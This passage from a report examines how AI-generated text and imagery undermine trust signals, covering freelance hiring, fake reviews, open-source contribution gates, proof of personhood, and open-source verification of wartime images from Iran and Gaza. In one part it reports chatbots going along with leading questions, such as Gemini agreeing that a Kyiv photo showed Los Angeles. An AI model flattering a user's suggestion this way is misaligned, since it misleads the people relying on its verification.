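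Workers had been spending an average of only 1.47 minutes reading a job post and writing a proposal, so a tool that saved them less than two minutes was enough to disrupt the market.

The best-known figures from this research come from a simulation. Galdin and Silbert fitted a model to the data from before ChatGPT and then removed the written proposals, so employers saw only the price and facts such as reputation and country. Employers then hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Able workers tended to charge more, and without a proposal they could not show that they were worth it. Average wages fell by 5%. Employers were about as well off as before, because lower prices made up for weaker workers.

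Nobody has measured such a change in who gets hired on the real site. The model estimates ability from workers' effort and asking prices, and it removes all the information from proposals, although real proposals kept some of their value. Real employers can also message applicants or set a short test. The 19% is best read as an estimate of how much proposals had helped able workers.

### Whether employers turned to ratings or to price

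Employers on Freelancer.com seem to have relied more on ratings after ChatGPT's release. Galdin and Silbert found that employers valued a reputation score one standard deviation higher the same as a $27.96 price cut before ChatGPT and a $46.24 cut in 2024.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found a much smaller shift on the same site. They examined 5 million letters from the eight months around April 2023, when the site introduced its AI writing tool, and measured tailoring by the keywords a letter shared with the job post. The correlation between tailoring and a callback (a private message from the employer) fell by 51%, while the correlation between review scores and callbacks rose by only 5%. The two results are hard to compare, since one is a correlation from the tool's first months and the other a price equivalent from a year later, but both suggest a shift in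 favour of established workers. Cui and colleagues warn that this may hurt newcomers, though they found no change in the overall number of hires.

Results from Upwork, a rival site, suggest the opposite. Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, followed 49,610 workers from 2021 to March 2026 and estimated how well different parts of a worker's profile predicted demand for that worker. They compared fields where AI can do much of the work, such as translation, with fields it hardly affects. After ChatGPT's release, the combined contribution of self-descriptions, credentials and reputation to predicting demand fell by 7.8% in the most exposed fields relative to unexposed ones. The contribution of price rose by 1.1%, and by 1.8% in the final year. Siddiq and Zhang suggest that clients expect AI to even out the quality of the work, so they see less reason to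 pay for a better worker.

Part of that 7.8% follows from the method, which divides predicted demand into parts that add up to the total. Demand in the most exposed fields fell by about 7%, so some parts had to shrink. The rise in price is stronger evidence because it went against the general fall.

Every worker in the Upwork sample had won a contract in 2022, and 98% had at least one rating, so the study can't show whether having some record now matters more than having none. Clients might insist on a rating and then choose the cheapest worker who has one, which would fit the findings from both sites. A newcomer would then do badly even at a low price. Newcomers also face more competition. The average coding job in Galdin and Silbert's data attracted 29 applications before ChatGPT and 63 afterwards.

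Ratings are an imperfect replacement for cover letters. In Galdin and Silbert's model, everything visible about a worker apart from the proposal and price, including reputation, accounted for only about 3% of the differences in ability. But reputation predicted five-star results both before and after ChatGPT's release, so employers have some reason to rely on it.

### Generated reviews and stolen accounts

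Ratings are useful only if they come from real customers. If a product has 40 honest reviews averaging 3.5 stars, twenty fake five-star reviews raise the average to 4.0, and a language model can write all twenty in different styles within a minute. In experiments that Meng, Harvey and colleagues published in 2025, people correctly distinguished real product reviews from generated ones 50.8% of the time, no better than guessing. The language models they tested did no better. Detectors have improved greatly since then, but a two-line review contains little text for them to analyze.

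There are few good measurements of how common AI-written reviews are. In 2025 the detection company Pangram examined almost 30,000 reviews of popular Amazon products and judged about 3% to be AI-written. Of those, 93% carried the label "verified purchase", so shoppers can't use that label to avoid them. However, an AI-written review isn't necessarily fake, since a real customer may have asked a chatbot to tidy up a complaint. The count also leaves out praise that people were paid to write by hand. The share of fake reviews could therefore be higher or lower than 3%.

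Regulators have mostly targeted false claims of experience, whether a person or a machine wrote them. In the United States, a Federal Trade Commission rule in force since October 2024 forbids businesses to write, buy or sell reviews by people who don't exist or never used the product, expressly including AI-generated reviews. Knowing violations can bring penalties of more than $50,000 each. Britain banned fake reviews in April 2025 and requires sites that publish reviews to take reasonable steps against them, with fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. Since May 2022, traders in the European Union who display reviews have had to explain whether and how they check that the reviewers are real customers. These laws give large platforms a strong reason to act, but they do much less to deter a seller in another country who opens a shop under a new name every month.

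Criminals can also steal a good reputation. In the earlier example of a costly signal, a scammer who could take only 200 was deterred because a reputation cost 250 to build. If the scammer can buy a stolen login for 20, that protection disappears, even though the account's feedback is genuine. Thieves get these logins by phishing or by trying passwords leaked from other sites. Accounts their owners have stopped using are particularly useful because nobody notices the theft. Marketplaces can require a second login step, or warn buyers when a long-dormant account starts selling expensive goods. A buyer can also ask for a live video of the item to check that the person now using the account has it.

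The most damaging cases have been in software. Chiang (2026), in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*, points out that the malicious releases in two major attacks came from developer accounts that others already trusted. In the first, someone using the name Jia Tan earned that trust by doing real work on the compression tool xz for more than two years, became one of its maintainers, and in early 2024 published versions with a hidden back door. The second, a worm called Shai-Hulud, avoided the need to build trust by stealing developers' credentials in 2025 and using them to publish infected versions of their packages.

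### What each gate establishes

Many communities now set conditions that people must meet before they can take part. These gates differ in what they establish about a person.

| Gate | What passing it establishes | What remains unknown | How people get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum account age or score | The account is old, or others liked its posts | Who controls it now | Buying or stealing an old account |
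| Record of accepted work | Someone approved earlier contributions | Whether the next one is sound | Behaving well for a while, or stealing the account |
| Vouching or endorsement | A known member was willing to act as sponsor | How carefully the sponsor checked | Finding a careless sponsor |
| Passkey or face unlock | Someone unlocked a device | How many accounts that person has | Using several devices |
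| Proof of personhood | One unique human enrolled | Who uses the credential now | Renting or buying a credential |

Passing any of them is compatible with posting something false, or something a chatbot wrote.

### curl: false reports, then too many true ones

curl is a free tool for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. In 2019 its developers began a bug bounty, which pays people who report security flaws. By the time the programme ended, it had paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws, according to the blog of Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer. That is roughly $1,150 each. If a fabricated report costs a dollar's worth of effort to generate, sending it is profitable whenever it has more than about one chance in 1,150 of success.

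More than 15% of the flaws reported to curl used to be genuine. From 2025 the rate was below 5%, so for every real flaw curl's volunteers had to investigate at least 19 other reports, compared with fewer than six before. LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, reports that they first tried several remedies. They asked on a form whether the reporter had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. They banned some reporters, who could return the next day with a new account. Public shaming helped a little. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying for reports.

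Stenberg had also considered charging people to submit a report. In theory, a deposit refunded for genuine reports would deter people who send in guesses without costing careful researchers anything. Stenberg rejected the idea because international payments and disputed charges would create more work, and because a fee would keep out some people with real findings.

Reports fell off at first, but by April, Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) described a different problem. Reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025, although fabricated ones had practically stopped and the confirmed rate was back to 15–16%. Better AI models are a likelier reason for the higher quality than the end of the bounty, because developers from more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg that they saw the same trend. Bounties had probably made the earlier surge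 worse, but they can't explain all of it, because Ruby, Node and Rails also paid them and saw no meaningful rise.

Stenberg (2026) writes in *ignore the slop* that, by October, people had used AI to some extent in all of the hundreds of reports curl had received over the previous few months. A rule against AI would have excluded them all, including those that identified real flaws. Reporters now often attach a small program that triggers the problem. Such programs used to be hard to write but now take a prompt or two. Whoever or whatever wrote the program, maintainers can run it to test the claim directly, which none of the gates in the table does.

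But genuine reports take longer to deal with than false ones, because each real flaw needs a patch, an investigation of when it appeared, and a public advisory. In one week of October about ten reports arrived each day, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* for 24 October 2026. At April's confirmed rate, one or two of those ten would be new vulnerabilities.

The curl project responded by moving most of this work into the open. Since 26 October, reporters have had to post flaws of low or medium severity publicly, and only serious ones stay private. Stenberg (2026) explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that outsiders can then help assess reports and test fixes. Attackers can also read the reports and have slightly longer to exploit a flaw before users update, so some of the burden moves from curl's developers to its users. Stenberg considers this unfortunate but unavoidable.

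curl's gate for code changes also concentrates on the work. A proposed change, known as a pull request, must pass about 200 automated test jobs before any developer has to look at it, as Chiang notes. That was enough until autumn 2026, when AI-assisted changes rose steeply and some contributors seemed not to understand what their software had written. curl now lets each contributor have only two pull requests open at once, with or without AI. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* also asks reporters to explain problems briefly in their own voice. Nobody can prove that someone has done so, but a short report saves time even if a chatbot shortened it.

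### Vouching for contributors and endorsing authors

Mitchell Hashimoto, who created the terminal program Ghostty, took the opposite approach. His *Vouch* (2026) is a free tool that any GitHub project can add to check the person first. According to its documentation, the work of writing a change used to put off most unqualified people, until AI removed that filter.

A project that adopts Vouch keeps a plain text file of usernames. When someone opens a pull request, the software looks for their name:

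1. If the person is on the list, or already has permission to edit the code, the request goes to the developers as usual.
2. If the person isn't on the list, the software can close the request automatically.
3. A trusted member can add someone by writing "vouch" in a comment, or block them by writing "denounce", with a reason if they like.

Each project decides who may vouch and what a newcomer must do to be vouched for. Often a newcomer can offer only a written explanation of what they want to change and why, which a chatbot could also write. But the developer can ask a follow-up question before reading 500 lines of code, which makes a mistaken refusal or acceptance easy to correct.

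Projects can also import one another's lists, so that a person trusted in one is trusted in the next. This helps contributors who would otherwise start from nothing each time, but it also spreads mistakes. If each sponsor is right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all three sponsors in a chain will be right only about 86% of the time. Hasty denunciations spread just as easily. Because the lists are public, a developer built an index that collects them and gives each person a score, with more weight for vouches from popular projects. The developer, posting as rosslazer in *Show HN*, planned to let projects use it to approve contributors automatically. One volunteer's remark about one pull request could then affect how projects across GitHub treat someone, and that person may not know the score exists.

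Scientists have used a similar system for two decades. arXiv, the site where researchers in physics, mathematics and computer science post papers before peer review, requires new authors to have an endorsement. For years a university email address was usually enough. Since January 2026, first-time submitters have needed either both a university address and an earlier paper on the site, or a personal endorsement from an established author in the field. arXiv asks endorsers to judge only whether a paper suits the subject, so an endorsement shows that one researcher was willing to sponsor another, not that the results are correct.

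arXiv's computer science section added a second gate in October 2025. It stopped accepting review articles and position papers unless a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review, because language models had made such papers quick to produce. This relies on checks that someone else has carried out. It also delays them by months, in a field where a survey can be out of date before a journal accepts it.

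### Old accounts, present humans and unique humans

Many of Reddit's groups automatically remove posts from accounts that are too new or have too little karma, the score members earn when others vote for their posts. The check takes moderators no effort and stops people from creating dozens of accounts and posting from them the same day. It does little against people who create accounts a year ahead or buy old ones that already have karma. Some groups keep their thresholds secret to make them harder to game, so honest newcomers have to guess why their posts disappear.

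In March 2026 Reddit announced a check for accounts that behave like bots. The company asks their owners to show that a person is present, for example with a passkey, a login credential unlocked on a phone or computer with a fingerprint, face or code. Reddit doesn't need to learn who the person is, and most members never face the check. But one person can pass it for many accounts, then paste in text from a model. The check would catch a careless bot operator more easily than the researchers who deceived r/changemyview, who could have unlocked a phone whenever Reddit asked.

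Proof of personhood aims to establish that each account belongs to a different human. The best-known scheme is World, which Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded. A device photographs a person's irises and turns the pattern into a code, and the system issues a credential only if the code doesn't match anyone already enrolled. When the person joins a website, their phone produces a cryptographic proof that they hold a valid credential, along with a number that is the same each time they use that site but different on every other site. The website can use this number to refuse a second account without learning the person's name, but two websites can't use their numbers to link the person's accounts.

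Limiting each person to one credential would be valuable where numbers matter, as in votes and reviews, because someone who wanted 1,000 fake reviewers would need 1,000 people. Those people could still take money for their opinions or hand over their credentials. By 2023 traders were selling World credentials that other people had enrolled for. The scheme raises the price of fake votes and reviews from almost nothing to whatever payment the poorest participants will accept.

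People can replace a stolen password but not an iris, so a failure at enrolment could do lasting harm. Spain's data protection authority ordered World to stop collecting data in March 2024, and Kenya's High Court ordered it to delete Kenyans' biometric data in May 2025. Governments could issue similar credentials from passports or identity cards instead. That avoids a new biometric database, but it excludes people without papers and requires everyone else to trust the state with enrolment.

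### What gates cost newcomers, and the case for them

In February 2026, GitHub let projects turn pull requests off or restrict them to collaborators, people whom a project has already given access. In June it let them limit how many pull requests each outsider may have open and restrict who can open issues, the threads in which people report problems. Chiang worries more about the restriction on issues, because issues are the main way for people who don't write code to tell a project that something is broken. Since October, projects have been able to exempt older accounts, or people whose work they have accepted before, from the limit on open pull requests.

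Some projects accept no pull requests from outsiders. *PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026) describes tldraw and Flue, which have their own AI agents write the changes instead. Their reasoning seems sound if an outsider would only have asked a similar agent to make the same change. Most projects are less strict. Of 221 large or widely used projects on a list that Chiang cites, 24 ban AI-generated contributions, and most of the others accept AI-assisted work under conditions such as disclosure or human review.

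A rough calculation shows why a project might accept losing good contributors. Suppose strangers send it 100 changes, of which 10 are useful. Reviewing a change takes an hour, and a useful one saves the developers five hours. Reviewing all of them takes 100 hours and saves 50. If a vouching rule keeps out 90% of the useless changes and half of the useful ones, the developers spend 14 hours on review and save 25. The rule turns away five good newcomers, but the project gains 11 hours instead of losing 50.

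The answer changes if newcomers sometimes stay. Suppose that one useful contributor in 50 becomes a maintainer and gives the project 1,000 hours of work, which adds an average of 20 hours to the value of each useful newcomer. The project then gains a net 150 hours without the rule (250 gained for 100 spent) and 111 with it (125 gained for 14 spent). The rule's value therefore depends on how many future maintainers it turns away, which no project can measure because it can't count the people who gave up.

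*Changes to our Contribution Policies* (2026), from the game engine Godot, says that reviewing is tedious but rewarding when it teaches someone who may later become a reviewer. Volunteers find it much harder to justify the time if their advice goes to a machine. AI has increased the number of changes to review and reduced the chance that any one of them comes from a future colleague.

Defenders of gates can also reasonably reply that the 100 hours may not be available. Benefits that arrive in three years don't help a volunteer who is exhausted now. Stenberg wrote in 2026 that he was working more than ever before, so much that family members were worried. If a project's only maintainer quits, the project is closed to newcomers too. Limits on open requests seem to relieve some of this pressure with less harm to newcomers than vouching, because a stranger can still send in a first change. In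 GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*, Nicholas Tindle of AutoGPT says the limits have made the team want to review pull requests again. Mike McQuaid of Homebrew, a tool for installing software, says they still allow outside contributions, but at a level the project can handle. GitHub chose these testimonials to promote its own feature, and they don't include anyone whom a limit kept out.

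Restricting who can contribute reduces maintainers' workload more than it improves security. When Jazzband, a group that jointly maintained Python packages, announced that it was closing, it gave the danger of open membership as one reason. Chiang worries that projects will mistake restrictions on strangers for protection against attacks, when the attackers behind xz and Shai-Hulud used trusted accounts. A vouching list would not have stopped either attack. More reviewers and tighter control over who can publish a release would address those attacks more directly.

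Some of the most useful contributors have good reasons to avoid building up a posting history. An employee describing fraud at work, or someone asking a recovery group about a relapse, may open a new account for a single post. An age or karma threshold blocks them, and a member vouching for them would have to know who they are. A cryptographic credential could in principle let them in without naming them, but they would have to trust it when a mistake would hurt them most. Communities that depend on such posts can instead have a moderator read a new account's first message before it appears. This takes volunteers' time, and the moderator has to decide from the text alone whether the person is real.

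## How open-source investigators corroborate a picture

Witnesses to an airstrike often post from accounts with no history, and some could be arrested if identified. Ratings and vouching are little help in these cases, so open-source investigators check the picture against maps, satellite images, weather records and other people's footage. This way they don't have to trust whoever posted it, and much of the work takes only an internet connection and patience.

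### The routine, in order

1. Find the earliest copy. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, suggests taking a screenshot of a video and running it through image search tools such as Google and TinEye. A copy that predates the supposed event settles the matter.
2. Identify the uploader. Whoever posted first may have filmed the scene and still have the original file. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, also recommends looking for dubious content in the account's history.
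3. Match landmarks to maps and satellite images, which investigators call geolocation. In October 2026 a viral clip claimed to show hundreds of ships stuck in the Strait of Hormuz. The shoreline was that of Chittagong in Bangladesh, according to Full Fact's *Viral clip shows Bangladesh coast not ships stuck in Strait of Hormuz* (2026).
4. Fix the time, using shadows, weather reports and anything that changes, such as leaves or advertisements.
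5. Compare other footage of the same event, especially from different positions.
6. Archive everything. Posts disappear, so investigators save the page, the file and a hash, which is a short code that would change if anyone altered the file.
7. Publish the reasoning, so that other people can repeat each step and look for mistakes.

The first step is to find eyewitness footage quickly, before old and unrelated clips swamp it. EBU Spotlight's *Fact-Check Dispatch*, from the European Broadcasting Union, estimates that journalists have about 30 minutes to do this, and that this window is shrinking.

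In geolocation, one clear mismatch usually counts for more than several matches, because an image generator can easily include the right objects but a real photograph would show them in their actual positions. A picture of Iranians forming a human chain around the Bushehr nuclear plant included a chimney and a dome, as the real plant does. But the picture placed the chimney closer to the sea than the dome, and Full Fact pointed out in *Fake picture of human chain around Iranian power plant circulates online* that satellite images show the chimney further inland.

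### Telling the time from a shadow

On level ground, an upright object and its shadow give the height of the sun:

tan(sun's elevation) = height of object ÷ length of shadow.

A 2-metre post with a 3-metre shadow has a height-to-shadow ratio of 2/3, which means the sun is about 34 degrees above the horizon. Only the ratio matters, so an investigator can use a doorway or a person without knowing their exact height. The investigator then looks up when the sun was at that elevation at that place and date. In Tehran on 23 June, this happens at about 7:50 a.m. and 4:25 p.m. Morning shadows point west, so the shadow's direction shows which time is correct.

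On that date in 2025, Israeli strikes hit Tehran's Evin prison between 11:17 a.m. and 12:18 p.m. The sun was then at least about 74 degrees above the horizon, so the same post would have cast a shadow no longer than 60 centimetres. A clip in which the post cast a 3-metre shadow could not have shown the strikes.

The method gives only an approximate time. If the shadow could be anywhere from 2.8 to 3.2 metres long, the estimate varies by about 17 minutes, and sloping ground or a wide-angle lens adds more error. Around midday the sun's height barely changes, so a shadow's direction is more useful than its length. During the hour of the Evin strikes, shadows in Tehran turned by more than 50 degrees.

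Shadows alone also can't separate two dates on which the sun follows almost the same path, such as 28 February and mid-October. To tell them apart, investigators need leaves, weather or a known change to the scene. The Reuters Institute's *AI is undermining OSINT’s core assumptions. Here’s how journalists should adapt* describes a test in which staff of the human rights group WITNESS used AI to make a burnt-out supermarket in Kut, Iraq, look intact in a photograph, and added a timestamp of 15 October 2025. The chatbot Gemini said the shadows fitted the stated time of 10:45. It didn't mention that the building had burned down earlier that year until it was asked whether the picture showed the building's present state. Newer models may do better, but a person who checked only the shadows would make the same mistake.

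### Why ten copies count once

Likelihood ratios multiply when pieces of evidence are independent. Suppose a clip is five times as likely to appear if a strike happened as if it didn't. Clips from two unconnected people multiply the odds of a strike by 25, and clips from three multiply them by 125. If ten accounts repost one clip, the odds rise only fivefold, but a reader who mistook the accounts for ten witnesses would multiply the odds by almost ten million.

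The general rule for two items A and B is

ratio for A and B together = ratio for A × P(B given A, if true) / P(B given A, if false).

People repost convincing fakes about as readily as genuine clips, so a repost barely changes the odds that a clip is genuine. A second camera angle used to raise those odds much more. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of real strikes filmed once are also filmed from another position, while a forger with one fake could produce a matching second view 5% of the time. The second angle then multiplies the odds by 12. If generators raise the forger's success rate to 40%, it multiplies them by only 1.5. A second angle is still useful if it shows something hidden in the first, such as the back of a building, because investigators can compare that with a map.

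Copies can also look independent by accident. In March 2026 the German magazine *Der Spiegel* admitted that it had used an AI-manipulated picture from Iran. It had obtained such pictures through the agencies dpa Picture Alliance, ddp and Imago Images. All three got them from the French agency Abaca Press, which got them from one Iranian agency, SalamPix, according to *Fact check* (Baig and Kietzmann, 2026). An editor who found SalamPix pictures in all three catalogues would still have only one source. ANP, the largest Dutch news agency, removed about 1,000 pictures related to Iran. Baig and Kietzmann's own employer, the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, had used some too. It receives an average of 140,000 agency images a day, too many to trace individually.

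### A fake made from a real photograph: Evin prison

At 12:05 p.m. on 23 June 2025, while the strikes on Evin prison were still under way, an X account called KarNiloufar posted a short black-and-white video that looked like security footage of an explosion destroying the prison gate. Israel's foreign minister shared it. DW's *Fact check* (2025) reports that the *New York Times*, the BBC and the German broadcaster ARD featured or referred to the video and later withdrew it.

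The gate in the video was that of Evin prison. Grainy footage without colour makes a reverse image search harder, but fact-checkers found a photograph of the entrance, apparently from January 2023, that matched the video down to the missing tiles on the left. The shrubs were bare in both, but Tehran's shrubs have leaves in June, and pictures of the actual damage showed trees and bushes in full leaf. CBS News reported that the sign above the door was also wrong. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, found the file too compressed to analyse easily, but thought that somebody had probably used a tool that turns images into video on the old photograph.

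Geolocation could not distinguish a fake from a real recording here, because a fake generated from a photograph of the gate would match the gate equally well. The match therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 1. It was also too close, because two recordings made more than two years apart should not show the same bare twigs.

The Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, then investigated the uploader, KarNiloufar. *We Say You Want a Revolution* (Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues, 2025) linked the account to more than 50 fake X profiles. The first 37 identified posted during the same hours, through the same less common version of X, and used identical strings of hashtags. All were created in 2023, and almost all stayed silent until January 2025. Within half an hour of the video, two other accounts in the network claimed to have heard the explosions, so there appeared to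 be three separate witnesses. From 12:36 the accounts urged people in Tehran to go to the prison and free the inmates, and told them the area was safe. One of these posts got 46,000 views, but hardly anyone saw the others.

Fittarelli and colleagues think an Israeli government agency, or a contractor working closely with one, most likely ran the network. They argue that a video posted during the bombing suggests advance knowledge, but it appeared 48 minutes after the first strike, and animating an old photograph takes much less time. A second video, professionally edited and posted within an hour of the last strike, is better evidence of preparation.

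The video was fake, but Israel confirmed the strike, which Iranian authorities said killed 80 people. Confirming that an event happened does not confirm that a clip is a recording of it. Another video from that month, of a strike on Borhan Street in Tehran's Tajrish district, remained in dispute even though everyone accepted that the strike happened. Some investigators declared the video genuine after matching it to buildings and other footage, while AI detection specialists noticed local blurring and an explosion that affected motorcycles and pedestrians unnaturally. The WITNESS paper treats the case as unsolved.

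### A real photograph called fake: the graves at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of American and Israeli attacks on Iran, missiles hit an elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Airwars (2026), which records civilian casualties, reports that at least 157 people died, most of them children. On 3 March Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, posted a photograph of rows of small, freshly dug graves.

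*Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) describes how opposition accounts in the Iranian diaspora immediately called a photograph of a burial site AI-generated. In India, the X user Shashank Shekhar Jha said that another photograph of the same site came from Indonesia during the Covid pandemic. Investigators need different evidence to refute each claim.

In *Mass burial of students in Iran*, the Indian fact-checking site Alt News used a reverse image search to trace the photograph to Araghchi's post and found that it had also appeared on the Reuters website a day earlier. The site then compared one of the photographs with Google Maps and concluded that it showed the cemetery in Minab, Iran, which rules out Indonesia as the location.

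Matching the photograph to the cemetery is weaker evidence against the claim that it was AI-generated. As the Evin video showed, a forger can start from a real picture of the right place, and someone could in principle have added graves to a view of the cemetery. Reuters credited an Iranian government media office and an Iranian news agency, and four photographs of the site came from an Iranian embassy, so these copies were not independent of the Iranian state. A later satellite image of the cemetery would be a more direct test. Alimardani and Rigot report that later verification confirmed that the photograph was authentic.

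People also had a plausible reason to be suspicious, because an AI-made picture of the burial was circulating at the same time. Full Fact traced that picture to an account that had described it as AI-generated.

The evidence for the strike itself was much more independent. DW rejected a claim that video of the attack on the school came from Peshawar in Pakistan. New Lines Magazine's *Investigation Debunks Claims IRGC Bombed Iranian School* (2026) ran a reverse image search on footage of the school, then matched trees and building outlines on Google Earth and OpenStreetMap. When the Iranian news agency Mehr released a video of a missile landing, the Associated Press used a flat-roofed building, power lines and vehicles to independently work out where it was filmed, Frankel reported. Bellingcat identified the missile as a Tomahawk, which only the United States possessed among the countries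 fighting in the war, according to PolitiFact.

Mehr had an obvious interest in blaming the United States, so its video needed outside support. Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) used a satellite image from 10:23 that morning to help time the attack, along with pictures from the company Vantor. Human Rights Watch (2026) counted at least eight impact sites in an image from a rival company, Planet Labs. Both companies are American and had no reason to help Iran, so their images provide independent support that another video from Iranian state media would not.

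### Altered satellite images

Because satellite images are so useful for exposing fakes, people now fake them too. In March 2026 the *Tehran Times*, a newspaper linked to the Iranian state, posted "before" and "after" pictures of an American radar in Qatar that Iran had supposedly destroyed. The post received over 950,000 views. DW's *Fact check* (2026) established that the pictures showed a US naval base in Bahrain. The "before" picture matched a Google Earth image from February 2025, with every vehicle in the same position. The "after" picture was AI-generated, and some of the buildings had changed shape. Iran had attacked the Bahrain base, however, and real satellite images showed the damage.

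DW also found an X account posing as MizarVision, a satellite intelligence company in Shanghai that does not use X. The account had posted a picture of a burning refinery in Qatar in which all the smoke plumes were at nearly the same stage because somebody had copied one plume several times.

An AI generator can alter the copy of a satellite image that people see on social media but not the original in the satellite company's archive, so investigators look for the image at its source. During an attack on Niamey airport in Niger, the satellite company Vantor used its own imagery to help show that pictures of a burning terminal were fake, according to Dawn's *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US Iran war disinformation*.

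Map services sometimes alter images too. Strick (2026), in *OSINT Field Notes #13*, shows a Russian military site near St Petersburg that Yandex Maps had covered with repeated squares of fake forest. Other providers' images showed the buildings underneath. Comparing two providers' images would also expose a subtler edit, unless both had hidden the same place.

This defence depends on access to recent satellite images. Early in the war Planet Labs extended its delay on images of the region from four days to two weeks, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears*. In April it stopped releasing daily images of the Middle East. Satellite companies don't want armies to use their images to choose targets, but a fake can now circulate for weeks before the public can compare it with the real site. Bellingcat has partly filled the gap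 with a damage map that uses free images from the European Space Agency's Sentinel satellites, according to MiGFlug's *Tracking Destruction From Space* (2026). These images are much coarser, so they can indicate that a building was probably damaged but cannot show what hit it.

### Al-Ahli: genuine footage, conflicting answers

Respected investigative teams could disagree even before AI fakes were a serious problem. On the evening of 17 October 2023, an explosion struck the grounds of Al-Ahli Arab hospital in Gaza City, and hundreds of people were reported dead. Several newsrooms at first cited Gaza's health ministry, which blamed an Israeli strike. Visual investigators then studied bystanders' videos and in some cases contradicted one another, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *The Future of Visual Investigations, If We Can’t Trust Our Eyes*.

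The disagreement was about what the footage meant. A live television broadcast had shown a bright object exploding in the night sky shortly before the hospital blast. The Associated Press and others thought it was a rocket from Gaza that had failed and fallen on the hospital. A week after the blast, the *New York Times* concluded from synchronised footage from several cameras that the object had come from Israel and exploded about two miles from the hospital, so it probably had nothing to do with the blast.

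One camera shows only the direction of a distant light, which could be close and low or far away and high. A second camera elsewhere gives another direction, and the light is where the two lines of sight cross. Several teams working from the same broadcast can therefore all make the same mistake, so their agreement adds little. Video also could not make up for the lack of weapon fragments that outsiders could examine. At Minab, by contrast, the missile was recognisable on film.

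The Associated Press later amended its analysis when new videos appeared but kept its overall assessment. CNN added an editor's note, and the *Times* acknowledged problems with its early coverage. Geolocation and timing are most useful for establishing where and when something happened, but they often don't show who caused it, which is usually what readers most want to know.

### What investigators say has changed

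*When seeing is no longer believing* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) summarises *Columbia Journalism Review* interviews, including one with the verification expert Henk van Ess. He warns of "hybrid AI" pictures, which are authentic except for one detail, such as the badge on a soldier's uniform. The buildings and shadows are right, and the uploader may be genuine. Investigators might catch the change by finding another photograph of the same soldier, but only if they think to question the badge. Van Ess thinks anyone who relies only on a detector, or only on traditional detective work, will probably fail.

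Alison Killing of the *Financial Times* says that far less footage comes out of Iran and Gaza than came out of Syria and Ukraine. After the attacks began in February 2026, Iran's government cut internet connectivity to about 1% of normal. EBU Spotlight's *AI on the frontlines* reports that some people in the United Arab Emirates deleted their posts because they weren't sure the country's strict rules allowed them. Investigators therefore have fewer genuine angles to compare, which makes a single video harder to test. The number of fakes has also grown, and the *New York Times* identified more than 110 AI-generated images and videos in the first two weeks of the war.

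Costs have also risen. Manisha Ganguly, who leads visual forensics at the *Guardian*, says that investigators once needed little more than a laptop and a phone but may now need expensive software. In the Reuters Institute's *New York Times’ Malachy Browne on the future of visual investigations*, Browne, a founder of the newspaper's visual investigations team, expects shrinking newsroom budgets to be a major problem.

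Browne also describes using AI to save time. Early in the war in Gaza, his team had a model search satellite images for bomb craters in areas that Israel had designated as safe. It found more than 500 that were consistent with 2,000-pound bombs, and a reporter then checked every one, since a water tower can look like a crater. WITNESS got worse results when it asked chatbots for verdicts. ChatGPT suggested two real border crossings as the location of an AI-generated scene labelled "Gaza border". Gemini correctly placed a photograph in Kyiv when asked neutrally, but agreed that it showed Los Angeles when the question suggested that. Investigators can use a model to suggest locations, but they still have to compare the picture with the map themselves.

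Some fact-checkers now rely mainly on detectors. In November 2026, Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) rejected a video of damage to the Kerch bridge in Crimea because two online tools identified it as AI-generated, one of which also linked it to Google's software. Running a detector is much quicker than working out where a video was filmed, but it does not establish whether the bridge was damaged.

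Other investigators have moved from checking single items to investigating the people and systems that produce them. *Turning OSINV inside the machine* (Di Salvo, 2026) describes journalists investigating bot networks, algorithms and generative AI systems. The Citizen Lab's work on the Evin video shows that one investigation can discredit everything a network posts. But this work takes months, so the war that prompted the fakes may be over before it is finished.

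### Can the public check the work?

Investigators publish their methods partly so that others can correct them. Browne adds that this can bring in sources who know more. But people who want to discredit real pictures have learned to imitate the look of an investigation.

On 1 March 2026 Erfan Kouchari photographed the aftermath of a strike on Niloofar Square in Tehran for a state-affiliated news agency. An X user then posted coloured "heatmaps" of the pictures, along with answers from Gemini and ChatGPT, and declared the pictures very likely AI-generated. Specialists consulted for *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* (anlen and Alimardani, 2026) said the heatmaps did not resemble real forensic ones, and one believed the heatmaps themselves were AI-generated. Kouchari posted his originals beside the heavily edited versions but later deleted the post, which survives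 in screenshots that anlen and Alimardani had saved.

A second photographer, Hamid Vakili, had photographed the same scene seconds later from another position. This is good corroboration, but it is not fully independent, because both men's pictures came through the same Iranian agency and through Abaca, the French company that had also distributed SalamPix's fakes.

A week later, an account calling itself a research institute claimed that a *New York Times* photograph of a crowd in Tehran was fabricated. Its thread, viewed more than 600,000 times, used error level analysis, which looks for parts of a picture that respond differently to compression. The journalist Craig Silverman, who calls such displays "forensic cosplay", exposed the mistake. The account had analysed a screenshot of an Instagram post, and taking a screenshot changes the compression of the whole picture.

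Published methods help the public most when ordinary readers can repeat a step and might get a different answer. Anyone can open a map and check whether the chimney at Bushehr is inland of the dome. Few people can judge a heatmap or recognise a Tomahawk, so for most readers such evidence mainly makes the analysis seem authoritative. Most readers probably never repeat even the easy steps, but they can still benefit if a few capable outsiders do. That benefit is limited because, according to anlen and Alimardani, the false analysis of the *Times* photograph reached far more people than any correction would. Forgers also learn from published methods, for example to put leaves on the shrubs in a fake video set in June.

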